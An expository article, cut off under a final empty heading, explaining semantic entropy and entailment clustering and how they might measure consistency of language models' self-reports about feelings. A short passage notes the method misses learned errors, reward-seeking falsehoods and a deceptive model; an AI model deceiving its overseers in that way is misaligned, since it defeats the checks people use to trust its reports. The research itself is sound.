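# Semantic entropy and entailment clustering for language models' free-text reports about their inner states

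## Why the same question about inner states gets different answers, and how to count them

Semantic entropy measures how much a language model's answers to one question differ in meaning. To compute it, a researcher asks the model the same question several times, sorts answers with the same meaning into "meaning clusters", and calculates how widely the answers spread across the clusters. A group at Oxford developed the method to catch one kind of factual error, where the model makes up one answer and then a different one on the next try.

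Models also give varying answers to questions about themselves. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) use the term self-report for a model's statements about its own nature, inner workings or behaviour. This section deals with self-reports about states, such as feelings, preferences and what the model is processing. Whether semantic entropy works on them depends mostly on how the answers are sorted into groups with the same meaning.

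Suppose someone asks a chatbot "Do you have feelings?" ten times, in a fresh conversation each time. Here are ten invented answers, shorter and tidier than real ones:

1. No, I don't have feelings.
2. Feelings are not something I have.
3. No. I feel nothing.
4. I don't have feelings the way you do.
5. Not in the human sense, no.
6. Probably not.
7. I honestly can't tell whether I do.
8. I may have something like feelings.
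9. Yes, though they are nothing like yours.
10. Some conversations feel lighter than others.

The ten answers are all worded differently, but it is harder to say how many meanings they express. Sorting them only by verdict gives three groups: six answers that lean towards no, three that lean towards yes, and one that does neither. A finer sorting puts the flat denials (1 to 3) in one group and the denials of human feelings only (4 and 5) in another, and keeps every other answer separate, which makes seven groups. There is a case for the finer sorting, because a system could lack feelings like ours and have some of another kind. Answers 4 and 9 are therefore compatible, even though the first leans towards no and the second towards yes.

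A single answer can make more than one claim. *AI and Consciousness* (2026) reproduces chatbots' answers to "Are you conscious?" from March and April 2026. Gemini 3 Flash answered no, denied having a self, feelings or a subjective inner life, added that it does not exist between chats, and compared itself to a high-tech library. If a second sample kept the "no" but left out the claim about not existing between chats, it would be unclear whether to count the two as the same answer.

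### Where the variation comes from

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. An early difference, such as starting with "I" instead of "No", changes the text that all later draws depend on, so answers to the same question can differ widely.

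Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the token probabilities before each draw. Near zero, the most likely token is almost always drawn, and at high values unlikely tokens are drawn more often. The random seed is the number that starts the sequence of draws. The same seed and set-up should in principle give the same answer, but Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, points out that the usual graphics hardware, running at low numerical precision, does not guarantee this.

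Comșa and Shanahan's appendix shows how much noise a high temperature can add. They asked Gemini 1.0 to write a sentence about elephants and then to judge, from that sentence, whether its own temperature was high or low. Of the ten high-temperature answers they print, some are barely English. Eight conclude "high" and two conclude "low", so under ten wildly different wordings there are two verdicts. (The ratio is not a measurement, since Comșa and Shanahan included the two wrong answers on purpose.)

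Experimenters can't always control temperature any more. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, lists temperature as a parameter that Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 5 ignore. Anyone who samples these models repeatedly gets whatever amount of randomness the provider has set.

There is some evidence that self-reports vary more than answers to other questions. In *Self-Referential Induction Increases Response Instability Relative to Unresolvable and Verifiable Questions*, Balani and Panda (2026) asked Gemini twelve questions, collecting 30 independent answers to each at temperature 0.7. Four questions were about subjective experience, four were about philosophical topics such as free will, and four had checkable answers. They had a language model reduce each answer to its core claim, turned the claims into embeddings (lists of numbers that place similar sentences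 close together), and defined instability as one minus the average similarity between pairs. Instability was 0.343 for the questions about experience, 0.192 for the philosophical ones and 0.105 for the checkable ones.

Only the questions about experience came after the model was prompted to attend to its own processing, so the prompt may be responsible for part of the gap. The measure is also hard to interpret, because embeddings reflect differences in an answer's reasoning as well as in its conclusion. One checkable question, about a piece of code, scored 0.187, slightly above free will at 0.181, although all 30 answers to it were correct. Balani and Panda acknowledge that embedding similarity separates a paraphrase from a change of stance less well than an entailment test would.

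### When two answers have the same meaning

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of labelling whether one text entails another, contradicts it, or is neutral towards it. "Some men are playing football in the park" entails "Some men are playing a sport", contradicts "There is nobody in the park", and is neutral towards "The men are old friends". Entailment may hold in only one direction. "Some men are playing a sport" does not entail the football sentence, since the men may be playing tennis. The strictest version of semantic entropy therefore treats two answers as the same only if each entails the other. The system that assigns the labels, here called the entailment judge, is either a small classifier trained on labelled pairs or a general language model with a suitable prompt.

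In logic, a conclusion follows from its premises if every interpretation that satisfies the premises also satisfies the conclusion (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026, *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*). NLI labels are looser. To build one of the standard collections, Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017, *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*) gave crowdworkers a sentence and asked them to write one that was "definitely correct", one that might be correct and one that was "definitely incorrect", using the sentence and "what you know about the world". A majority vote of five people set the final label for each test and development pair, and the vote was unanimous for 58.2 percent of these pairs.

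An NLI label usually records what a typical reader would infer, and readers differ. One of the printed examples is a first-person statement of preference, where annotators judged whether "I am a lacto-vegetarian" implies that the speaker enjoys cheese too much to give up dairy. Three of the votes shown are for neutral and one is for entailment. In an earlier collection, *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015), five annotators split across all three labels on a caption about a happy woman in a fairy costume.

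This looseness matters for the ten answers. A typical reader hears "Not in the human sense, no" as a no and would probably let it entail "I don't have feelings", though a logician would not. Answer 10 is even less direct, because it never mentions having feelings and the reader has to work out what "lighter" stands for. *Entailed Between the Lines* (2025) calls this implied entailment, where the reader must also draw on world knowledge, conversational habit or figurative language, and finds that most NLI benchmarks consist disproportionately of explicit entailment. A classifier trained on such data has presumably had few examples like answer 10 to learn from.

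Some of the difficulty would remain even with a perfect judge. *Calibrated?* (2026), which applies semantic entropy to medical questions, calls the clustering of open-ended answers "inherently underdetermined" because several groupings can be valid, depending on the level of abstraction. It argues that the method needs only a reasonable grouping. That seems fair in medicine, where the purpose of the question determines the level, so two answers that recommend the same drug belong together. It is much less clear what would determine the level for "Do you have feelings?"

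### From groups to a number

Entropy measures how hard it is to predict which group the next answer will fall into. The smaller a group's share of the answers, the more surprising it is to draw an answer from it. An answer's surprise is the negative of the natural logarithm of its group's share. Entropy is the average surprise over all the answers, measured in nats because the logarithm is natural.

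If all ten answers fall in one group, no answer is surprising and the entropy is 0. If they split evenly between two meanings, each group has a share of one half, so the surprise of every answer, and therefore the entropy, is ln 2, or about 0.693 nats.

| How ten answers fall into groups | Entropy in nats |
|---|---|
| All ten together | 0 |
| Five and five | 0.693 |
| The verdict reader's groups: six, three, one | 0.898 |
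| The fussier reader's groups: three, two and five single answers | 1.834 |
| Ten single answers | 2.303 |

The third and fourth rows describe the same ten answers. The model did nothing different between them, and yet the score doubles.

The number of samples also matters. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a blog post by OATML, the Oxford machine learning group behind the method, says that more answers are better but "5 or so is plenty" for spotting made-up facts. Self-reports may need more, because the answer somebody cares about may be a rare one, and an answer that a model gives one time in twenty will be missing from about six in ten runs of ten samples.

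### Why not just ask for yes or no

Researchers often avoid the counting problem by having the model choose from a list. *Don't Ask* (2026) studies numeric self-ratings and reads them from the model's probabilities over the digits, which give the spread without repeated sampling. *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models* (2026) uses about fifty base questions of the form "Is it true that you have subjective experiences?" and negated versions of them.

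Forcing a model to answer in a fixed format can change its answer. Šekrst asked a small chat model, OLMo 2 with one billion parameters, each of several questions 25 times at temperature 0.8. It answered "Are you conscious?" with 23 denials and 2 assertions. When she asked for one word without hedging, an instruction that favours neither yes nor no, it gave 15 denials, 9 assertions and one answer that fitted neither label. If each label counts as one meaning, the entropy rises from 0.28 to 0.80 nats. The samples and the model are tiny, and Šekrst labelled the answers by keyword. Still, a format that pushes a model towards assertions it rarely makes otherwise is a poor way to find out what it would report.

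Free-text answers preserve qualifications such as "not in the human sense" or "I can't tell". Semantic entropy would measure how consistent these qualified answers are across repeated samples, using only their text. Šekrst mentions that Anthropic has committed to interviewing each model before retiring it and recording its preferences. Such a measure would be useful there, because a preference stated in one interview is a single sample and might not appear in the next nine.

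### A stable report can be false

Semantic entropy is 0 whether a model gives ten identical denials of having feelings or ten identical claims to have them. It measures how stable the report is, so it can't show whether the report is true.

A self-report can be stable across samples and still be false. Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini for a short poem about elephants and a description of its creative process. One answer claimed that it had "read the poem aloud several times", which it had no means of doing. A sample in their appendix, from an older version of Gemini, contains the same claim almost word for word. The claim would still be false if every answer repeated it. On their account, a self-report is introspective only if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped to cause the report. Agreement between samples cannot establish that a report meets these conditions.

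A model can also repeat itself for ordinary reasons, without any such cause. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives two grounds for discounting self-reports: the training text is full of human descriptions of inner life, and a model can play a character that claims consciousness or one that denies it. Either could make a model's reports very consistent.

Stable answers can still be false. OATML warns that semantic entropy will miss errors that training has put into the model. For factual questions, a researcher can find out how often this happens by comparing the answers with an answer key, but self-reports about feelings have no answer key. A high entropy score is also ambiguous. The model could be making up a new report each time, or giving several fair but partial descriptions of one thing.

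### Wrong splits and wrong merges

Clustering can fail by putting two answers with the same meaning in different clusters (a wrong split) or two answers with different meanings in the same cluster (a wrong merge).

OATML gives a factual example of each error. The system once separated answers that gave a full date from answers that gave only the year, because the full date entails the year but not the reverse. This made the model look uncertain when it was not. Another time, the system grouped "brain" with "central nervous system" as answers to which part of the body encephalitis inflames, although the question depends on that distinction. Both errors could easily occur with self-reports. Gemini's "no" with the library comparison and a bare "no" could be separated just as the date and the year were. Šekrst's keyword patterns would make the opposite error by counting "I do not know whether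 I have feelings" as a denial, because it contains "I do not".

A wrong split usually raises the entropy. If the judge divides ten answers with one meaning into two groups of five, the score goes from 0 to 0.693. A wrong merge usually lowers it. If a model answers yes five times and no five times, and the judge puts all ten answers in one group, the score drops from 0.693 to 0, the same as for a model that gives the same answer every time.

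The "usually" is there because a misplaced answer often involves both errors, leaving its own group and joining a wrong one. Suppose the correct grouping is six and four, which gives a score of 0.673. Moving one answer from the smaller group to the larger lowers the score to 0.611, and the reverse move raises it to 0.693. Errors can also cancel. If a judge swaps two answers between the groups, both are misplaced but the score is still 0.673.

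*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared clusters from entailment judges with those of a human rater and found agreement of 0.61 to 0.89 on three measures where 1 is perfect. The score can be right even when the clusters are wrong, so someone has to read the answers inside them. OATML recommends doing this with examples from one's own use case before relying on the method.

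## Short factual answers: the experiment that established the method

Semantic entropy began with questions that have short factual answers. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced the method, and OATML tested it on a larger scale in a 2024 paper in *Nature*. One example in the 2024 paper is "What is the target of Sotorasib?", where Sotorasib is a cancer drug. A language model may answer KRAS G12C, which is correct, and on the next try KRAS G12D, which is not. OATML calls an answer like the second a confabulation, meaning that it is both wrong and arbitrary, since a different random seed would have produced a different answer.

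### Sampling ten answers

OATML's researchers prompt the model to answer each question "in a single brief but complete sentence". The model produces ten answers at temperature 1, with only the random seed changing between them. To exclude very unlikely tokens, the software considers only the 50 most likely tokens at each step, and of these only the smallest set that holds 90 percent of the probability. The model also gives one answer at temperature 0.1, which the researchers treat as its best attempt and check for correctness. They use the other ten to measure the spread.

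A higher temperature brings out more of the meanings a model might produce but makes each answer less accurate. Kuhn and colleagues got their best results at 0.5. At 1.5, many answers were nonsensical strings of words from the passage the model had been given, and the entailment judge was right about only 61 percent of the 100 cases they checked by hand. By 2024 OATML no longer found the method very sensitive to the details of sampling, but the earlier result shows that a judge can fail because the answers are bad.

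### Sorting them by the strict rule

The sorting procedure applies the strict rule, under which each answer must entail the other, to one answer at a time:

1. The first answer starts the first cluster.
2. The procedure compares the next answer with the first member of an existing cluster. The judge decides whether the old answer entails the new one, and then whether the new one entails the old.
3. If both verdicts are "entailment", the new answer joins that cluster. If not, the procedure tries the next cluster.
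4. An answer that matches no cluster starts its own.

Suppose that six of the ten answers about Sotorasib name KRAS G12C, three name KRAS G12D and one names a different protein, EGFR (the split is invented). The first G12C answer starts a cluster. The other five join it despite differences in wording, because answers such as "It targets the G12C mutant of KRAS" and "Sotorasib's target is KRAS G12C" entail each other. The G12D answers form a second cluster, because they neither entail the G12C answers nor are entailed by them. The EGFR answer forms a third cluster by itself.

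Comparing only with the first member saves a lot of work. The judge checks nine pairs if all ten answers agree and 45 if all ten differ. The shortcut assumes that sameness of meaning is transitive, so that an answer equivalent to one member of a cluster is equivalent to all of them. This holds for a perfect judge, but Kuhn and colleagues concede that a real one sometimes accepts pairs that are not quite equivalent, and that the clusters may then depend on the order of the answers. They saw no noticeable problem when they inspected their own results.

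### The two judges

Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa-large, a small language model fine-tuned on MNLI, Williams and colleagues' collection of labelled sentence pairs. OATML also tried general-purpose language models and settled on GPT-3.5 for the short-answer experiments. They gave GPT-3.5 the question and the two answers, asked "Does Possible Answer 1 semantically entail Possible Answer 2?", and required it to reply with one of the three NLI labels.

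Both judges receive the question along with the answers, because a short answer may entail nothing on its own. "Paris" means the same as "The capital of France is Paris" only when it answers a question like "What is the capital of France?" The researchers include the question in GPT-3.5's prompt. For DeBERTa, they put the question before each answer and have the model compare the two combined texts. The question matters at least as much for self-reports, since "Probably not" could answer almost any yes-or-no question.

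To test the judges, Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 samples from each of their two datasets by hand. DeBERTa agreed with them on 92.7 percent of the samples from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and on about 95 percent of those from CoQA, whose questions are about a supplied passage (95.5 percent in the main text, 95.3 in the appendix). For GPT-3.5, OATML's paper says only that its verdicts "agree well with human raters" and leaves the detailed evaluation to the supplementary notes.

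An accuracy of 92.7 percent means about 22 errors in 300. Most of the answers in these datasets shared a meaning. On CoQA, ten answers to a question fell into fewer than two clusters on average, so a judge that always output "same" would probably have scored well too. The figure also doesn't separate wrong merges from wrong splits. It shows that the judge works on short answers to trivia and reading questions, but assuming a similar figure for answers about feelings would be risky.

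### From clusters to entropy

Once the clusters exist, the standard version of the method needs a probability for each. The probability of a whole answer s to a question x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

P(s | x) = P(s₁ | x) × P(s₂ | s₁, x) × P(s₃ | s₁, s₂, x) × …

The probability of a cluster c is the sum over the answers in it:

P(c | x) = Σ P(s | x), for all answers s in c

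Semantic entropy is the entropy of these cluster probabilities:

SE(x) = −Σ P(c | x) ln P(c | x), summed over all clusters

Kuhn and colleagues illustrate the effect with a model that answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1. If the three wordings count as three different answers, the entropy is 0.943 nats. Merging the two Paris answers gives clusters of 0.9 and 0.1 and an entropy of 0.325. (The paper prints 0.31 and 0.16, which are these values divided by the number of groups.)

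Multiplying token probabilities penalises long answers. If every token has a probability of 0.8, a ten-token answer gets 0.107 and a twenty-token answer gets 0.012, even though the model was equally sure of each token. OATML therefore uses the average of the tokens' log-probabilities instead of their sum. This is called length normalisation, and OATML admits that it has little theoretical justification. Both answers in the example then count as 0.8, but their sum is 1.6, which can't be a probability. OATML therefore divides each cluster's total by the total for all clusters.

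The 2023 paper estimated the entropy differently, by averaging −ln P(c | x) over the clusters with equal weight. For clusters with shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, that formula gives 1.339 nats, and the 2024 formula gives 0.898. Scores from the two papers are therefore not on the same scale, even when the clusters are identical.

### The discrete version

Many companies do not reveal their models' token probabilities. When OATML ran its experiments, GPT-4 was one such model, so the group devised discrete semantic entropy, which takes the share of sampled answers in a cluster as the cluster's probability. With M answers in total and m of them in cluster c:

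P(c | x) ≈ m / M

For the invented Sotorasib answers, the shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their negative logarithms are 0.511, 1.204 and 2.303. The discrete semantic entropy is

0.6 × 0.511 + 0.3 × 1.204 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.898 nats

The ten answers about feelings got the same score when sorted by verdict into clusters of six, three and one. The formula depends only on the sizes of the clusters, so it gives the same result whether they stand for three incompatible drug targets or for "no", "yes" and "I can't tell".

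OATML found that the discrete version did about as well as the standard one. It is the natural choice for self-reports because it needs only text and avoids the problem of length. But its scores are coarse. With ten answers, the lowest possible score is 0, when all agree, and the next is 0.325, when one differs. Small samples also tend to miss rare meanings, which makes the estimated entropy too low. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* checks ten-answer estimates against a value computed from 100 answers with token probabilities. That value is also an estimate, because the true entropy is unknown.

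### What the 2023 and 2024 experiments found

To test the method, the researchers asked whether high entropy goes with wrong answers. Their main measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen question the model got wrong has higher entropy than a randomly chosen question it got right. A perfect predictor of wrong answers scores 1, and a coin toss scores 0.5.

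In 2023, Kuhn and colleagues used OPT, a family of open models from Meta with up to 30 billion parameters. With the largest model, semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA. On TriviaQA, ten answers to the same question formed an average of 1.89 clusters when the model was right and 3.89 when it was wrong. Counting the clusters alone gave an AUROC of 0.79 on TriviaQA but only 0.66 on CoQA.

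The 2024 experiment used five datasets: TriviaQA, SQuAD (general knowledge), BioASQ (life sciences), NQ-Open (questions people had typed into Google) and SVAMP (arithmetic word problems). OATML drew 400 test questions from each and withheld the accompanying passages, because the models made too few mistakes to study when given them. The six models were three sizes of LLaMA 2 Chat, two of Falcon Instruct, and Mistral Instruct. Their answers averaged 96 characters, and GPT-4 marked them against the reference answers.

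Averaged over the 30 combinations of dataset and model, the results were as follows.

| Method | How it scores a question | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | spread of the sampled answers over meaning clusters | 0.790 |
| P(True) | the model sees sampled answers and judges whether its best answer is true | 0.698 |
| Naive entropy | spread over exact wordings, without clusters | 0.691 |
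| Embedding regression | a classifier trained on the model's internal state | 0.687 |

At 0.790, semantic entropy still ranks about one pair in five in the wrong order. The comparison with naive entropy best shows the effect of clustering, because naive entropy uses the same sampled answers and token probabilities but doesn't group the answers by meaning. Clustering added about 0.10. The gain was much smaller in 2023, when semantic entropy reached 0.828 on TriviaQA and length-normalised entropy without clusters reached 0.802. Those TriviaQA answers were mostly a word or a short phrase, and there are few ways to phrase a name. Full sentences can be reworded in many more ways, so clustering matters more for them, and self-reports are usually even longer.

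These models are now several generations old, so the figures are mainly of historical interest. They still show that, for short factual answers, disagreement in meaning between samples is a sign of error.

### How the method fares in later comparisons

More recent comparisons have been less favourable. In *OpenHalDet*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested 16 methods for detecting false answers on 17 datasets under the same conditions. The table gives the AUROC for four of these methods, averaged over up to eight question-answering datasets.

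| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.625 | 0.660 | 0.590 | 0.587 |
| Word overlap between samples | 0.657 | 0.710 | 0.595 | 0.609 |
| Entailment check against the main answer | 0.737 | 0.698 | 0.626 | 0.629 |
| Perplexity of the main answer | 0.760 | 0.712 | 0.666 | 0.672 |

Perplexity measures how low a probability the model assigned to the words of one answer. It needs no repeated sampling, and it beat semantic entropy on all four models. Even plain word overlap did slightly better than semantic entropy. On mathematical problems, where the models wrote out their reasoning, semantic entropy scored about 0.51 for both Llama models, hardly better than chance.

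The drop from 0.790 is hard to interpret because Li and colleagues drew five answers per question where OATML drew ten, and their datasets include multiple-choice questions and questions about a supplied passage. The methods in the last two rows of the table might also come out ahead because they score the particular answer, so they can flag one that most of the samples contradict. Semantic entropy gives the question a single score, whichever answer the model finally gives. Scoring the particular answer helps catch false answers, but it matters less for self-reports, where a researcher wants to know how much the reports vary and has no final answer to approve or reject.

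Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, tested 21 methods on trivia, mathematics and programming tasks. The two that did best overall, Deg and EigV, use the similarity of every pair of sampled answers and never force the answers into separate clusters. Comparing samples with one another therefore still seems useful, but the all-or-nothing sorting may be the weaker part of semantic entropy. This sorting would presumably be least suitable for answers that partly overlap, as many self-reports do.

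Cherif (2026), in *HalluScan*, reports that on four models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, semantic entropy tended to be higher for correct answers than for false ones, the opposite of what the method predicts. This is a small, single-author preprint with 50 questions per subject area, so it shouldn't carry much weight. Still, it suggests checking whether higher entropy indicates false answers before using the score on a very small model.

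*From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) tests four models, including GPT-5.4, on seven benchmarks. It finds that measures of disagreement in meaning and measures of token uncertainty fail in different cases, so token probabilities can often still help identify wrong answers when the sampled answers all agree. Both measures fail when a model repeats a false answer with high confidence.

### Errors that repeat themselves

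That last failure follows from the design, which targets only arbitrary errors. OATML excludes errors learned in training, systematic failures of reasoning, and false statements a model makes in pursuit of a reward. Kuhn and colleagues add that their method does not protect against a model capable of deception.

The AUROC figures include such errors, since the researchers counted every wrong answer, whatever its cause. OATML therefore regards 0.790 as a lower bound on how well the method detects confabulations. It also infers that confabulations made up a large part of the mistakes, because semantic entropy did well compared with methods that can detect other kinds of error. That finding applies to the models of the time and to trivia-like questions, and can't be used to estimate how many false self-reports would be arbitrary. A model that learned a standard answer about its feelings in training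 may produce very few arbitrary false reports.

### When 1998 and 1 October 1998 count as different answers

OATML's earlier example of a full date being wrongly split from a bare year comes from the question "When was BSkyB's digital service launched?", about a British satellite broadcaster. The paper lists three of LLaMA 2's sampled answers: two are 1 October 1998 and one is 1998. The reference answer is 1998, and the model's best answer was 1 October 1998.

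The year does not entail the full date, so the strict rule puts the answers in two clusters. On the three printed answers alone, the discrete score would be 0.637 nats, close to the 0.693 of an even split between two meanings. The method flagged the answer as a confabulation, although the model's answers did not contradict each other. Naive entropy, which ignores meaning, classified it correctly.

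Both of the judge's verdicts are correct, so a better judge would not solve the problem. The strict rule separates the two dates because of a difference that OATML thinks is probably irrelevant to the question, though the split would be right for a quiz that asks for the exact day. In its experiment with longer texts, OATML used a relaxed rule, under which one-way entailment is enough if neither answer contradicts the other. That rule would put the two dates together.

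### What self-reports lack

The BSkyB answers are unusual for this experiment, because most pairs of answers to a factual question either mean the same thing or can't both be true. For example, sotorasib's target can't be both G12C and G12D. This incompatibility connects entropy to error. If ten answers split six, three and one among incompatible claims, at least four must be false, and a researcher can know this without knowing which claim is true.

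Self-reports often resemble the two dates. "No, I don't have feelings" entails "I don't have feelings the way you do", but the second doesn't entail the first, so the strict rule separates them as it does 1 October 1998 and 1998. Denying human feelings is also compatible with claiming feelings of another kind, so ten self-reports could fall into several clusters and all be true. A high score then shows that the reports differ, but not that some of them must be wrong.

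The factual answers were also short, with one claim each, because the prompt called for a single brief sentence. Using the same prompt for questions about inner states would make the answers easier to sort, but it would probably also remove many of the qualifications that are the reason for collecting free text. OATML itself says that the method is most natural for sentences with a single proposition, and that sameness of meaning is harder to apply to longer passages, which may agree only in part.

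The experiments also depended on reference answers, which self-reports about feelings lack. AUROC can't be calculated without them, so the evidence for semantic entropy on factual questions can't be reproduced for self-reports. Researchers could still repeat the hand-labelling that Kuhn and colleagues did on 300 samples, which required people to decide whether two answers mean the same thing. People can compare "Not in the human sense, no" with "Probably not" without knowing whether the model feels anything. They may disagree more often than they would about Paris, and a researcher would have to report that disagreement along with the judge's accuracy.

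## Paragraph-length biographies: answers that make several claims

A language model writing a short biography may get the person's birthplace and career right but make up a prize and a date of death. OATML's 2024 paper includes a second experiment on such biographies, which averaged 442 characters. This experiment is more relevant to self-reports than the trivia questions are, because a model that describes its inner states at any length also makes several claims.

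### Samples that change the subject

OATML rejected the obvious way to apply semantic entropy to a paragraph, which is to have the model write each sentence again several times, given the text so far, and cluster the versions. The new sentences often dealt with different aspects of the person, such as family in one and profession in another. The clusters then reflected the different orders in which the model could have put its facts, which has little to do with whether the facts are right.

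The same thing would happen if someone asked a model "What is going on in you as you work on this?" One sample might mention curiosity about the problem, another an effort to keep the wording simple, and a third a pull towards finishing. All three could be true of the same system, but none entails another. Ten such answers would therefore form ten clusters, with an entropy of 2.303 nats, the same as ten incompatible answers.

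Length alone pushes semantic entropy up. In *Beyond Semantic Entropy*, Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman (2025) found a rank correlation of 0.83 between the length of Llama 3.1 8B's answers to SQuAD questions and the number of clusters they formed. Once nearly every answer has its own cluster, discrete semantic entropy is almost the same for every question. They did not test paragraphs, and the answers in their question-answering tests averaged only four or five words.

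Resampling only a short continuation keeps the subject fixed. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) cut a text just before a name, date or other specific detail and sampled ten short continuations. With Llama 3.3 70B, the semantic entropy of these continuations detected false details with an AUROC of about 0.71, compared with 0.87 for a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activations. Perplexity also outperformed semantic entropy on a second set of prompts. A self-report could be cut after "When a problem is new, I notice", but that opening already commits the model to noticing something.

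### Six questions for every claim

OATML's solution was to turn each claim into questions and measure how consistently the model answers them. The researchers chose 21 people who have a Wikipedia page but little other coverage online, and GPT-4 wrote a biography of each. The resulting dataset is called FactualBio. The procedure has five steps:

1. A language model splits the biography into separate factual claims. GPT-4 found 150, about seven per person, and the researchers agreed with every split.
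2. For each claim, a language model writes six questions to which the claim could be the answer. The prompt forbids yes-no questions and asks the model not to use the claim's own facts in the question.
3. GPT-4 answers each question three times, in as few words as possible, with the preceding text of the biography in the prompt.
4. The procedure clusters the three answers together with the original claim and computes the discrete semantic entropy.
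5. The average over the six questions is the claim's score.

Including the original claim in step 4 helps reveal when the model has interpreted a question differently than intended, because the claim then falls in a different cluster from the new answers. With the claim included, each question has four items to cluster, so only five scores are possible: 0 if all agree, 0.562 for a split of three and one, 0.693 for two and two, 1.040 for two, one and one, and 1.386 if all differ.

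Answers had to be very short because GPT-4 otherwise gave ones that OATML describes as "long, convoluted and highly hedged". This restriction does little harm when the question is where somebody was born, but it would remove the qualifications from a self-report.

### How well the questions worked

The researchers checked the 150 claims by hand and found 45 to be false. They compared semantic entropy with two simpler methods. In the first, they asked GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. In the second, a version of P(True), GPT-4 judged each claim ten times, and the score was the share of "yes" verdicts. Semantic entropy had a clearly higher AUROC than both. It was also the best method for choosing which claims to discard until the most doubtful 20 percent had been removed, after which P(True) did slightly better.

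The result came from only 21 biographies by one model, but it has held up on newer models. *SeSE* (2025) uses the claim-by-claim version of discrete semantic entropy as a baseline on two datasets with 7,407 claims in total. The baseline's AUROC was 0.78 and 0.79 for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 0.83 and 0.85 for Gemini 3 Flash, higher than that of P(True) in all four cases. *SeSE*'s own method, which measures entropy on a graph of semantic relations, scored 0.01 to 0.06 higher than the baseline.

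Question-based methods did much worse in a second comparison. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, tested five models on biographies and on texts about science and geography. Methods that asked the model one question per claim reached an AUROC of only 0.56 to 0.65, even with the best of several ways of comparing the answers.

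Bouchard and colleagues blame the size of their claims, which were smaller than OATML's. One claim was "Katherine Ryan was an actor". The question "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?" has several right answers, since she is also a comedian, writer, presenter and singer, so varied answers don't indicate an error. "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" has one right answer but reveals it. A longer claim that lists all her professions would have avoided both problems. OATML had a similar problem, since poorly targeted questions were the main source of error in its procedure.

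### One-way entailment

For the biographies, OATML used DeBERTa to test for entailment because it gave the best AUROC on the training data. DeBERTa misses slightly more true entailments than GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. The strict rule requires entailment in both directions, so every miss causes a wrong split. OATML therefore adopted the relaxed rule, which accepts one-way entailment if neither answer contradicts the other.

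The relaxed rule also suits biographies. Suppose a biography includes the claim that a botanist was born in Graz in 1921, and the model answers "Graz" when asked for her birthplace. The claim entails the answer, but the answer doesn't entail the whole claim, which also includes the year. Only the relaxed rule therefore puts them in the same cluster, as with the two BSkyB dates. "Vienna" would still form its own cluster because it contradicts the claim.

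With self-reports, one-way entailment can put opposite answers together. Take three of the invented answers to "Do you have feelings?":

- "No, I don't have feelings."
- "I don't have feelings the way you do."
- "Yes, though they are nothing like yours."

The entropy of these three answers depends on their order in the sample. Read literally, the first and third each entail the second but contradict each other. If the second answer comes first, it starts a cluster that both of the others join, and the entropy is 0. If the flat denial comes first, the "yes" contradicts it and forms its own cluster, and the entropy is 0.637.

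Comparing each new answer with only the first member of a cluster causes the trouble, because sameness under the relaxed rule is not transitive. *Addressing Uncertainty in LLMs to Enhance Reliability in Generative AI* (2024) suggests that this shortcut may have caused the irrelevant answers in its clusters, since one mistaken match is enough to let an answer in. Comparing each new answer with every member would put the "yes" and the flat denial in separate clusters. The score for these three answers would then be 0.637 in any order, although the middle answer would still be grouped with whichever of the other two came first.

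### Ten answers containing the word "unclear"

GPT-4 often refused to answer the generated questions, which OATML had rarely seen LLaMA 2, Falcon or Mistral do. Refusals resemble one another, so they count as agreement and lower the score. Three refusals and one original claim give 0.562, the lowest score above 0. But if a model writes that the botanist was born in Graz and then refuses to give the birthplace, it has probably made the birthplace up. OATML therefore added a rule that the uncertainty counts as maximal if more than half the answers contain "not available", "not provided", "unknown" or "unclear".

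Suppose a model answers "It is unclear whether I have feelings" ten times out of ten. The answers are identical, so clustering gives an entropy of 0. But all ten contain "unclear", so the refusal rule replaces the 0 with 2.303, the maximum for ten answers, which is the score they would get if each had a different meaning.

If the model instead says "I can't tell whether I have feelings", none of the four strings appears and the score stays at 0. If five of the ten answers use each wording, exactly half contain "unclear", so the rule does not apply, and a good judge puts all ten in one cluster, for a score of 0. A sixth answer containing "unclear" would raise the score to 2.303. The rule would also count "How it works is unknown, but yes, I have feelings" as a refusal, even though it answers the question.

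The rule is a reasonable workaround for biographies, because a person's birthplace is a fact that the model has either learned or not. But in a self-report, "unclear" can be the answer itself, so anyone who reuses OATML's procedure for self-reports should switch the rule off and let such answers form a cluster like any other answers.

### The capital of Australia, with embellishments

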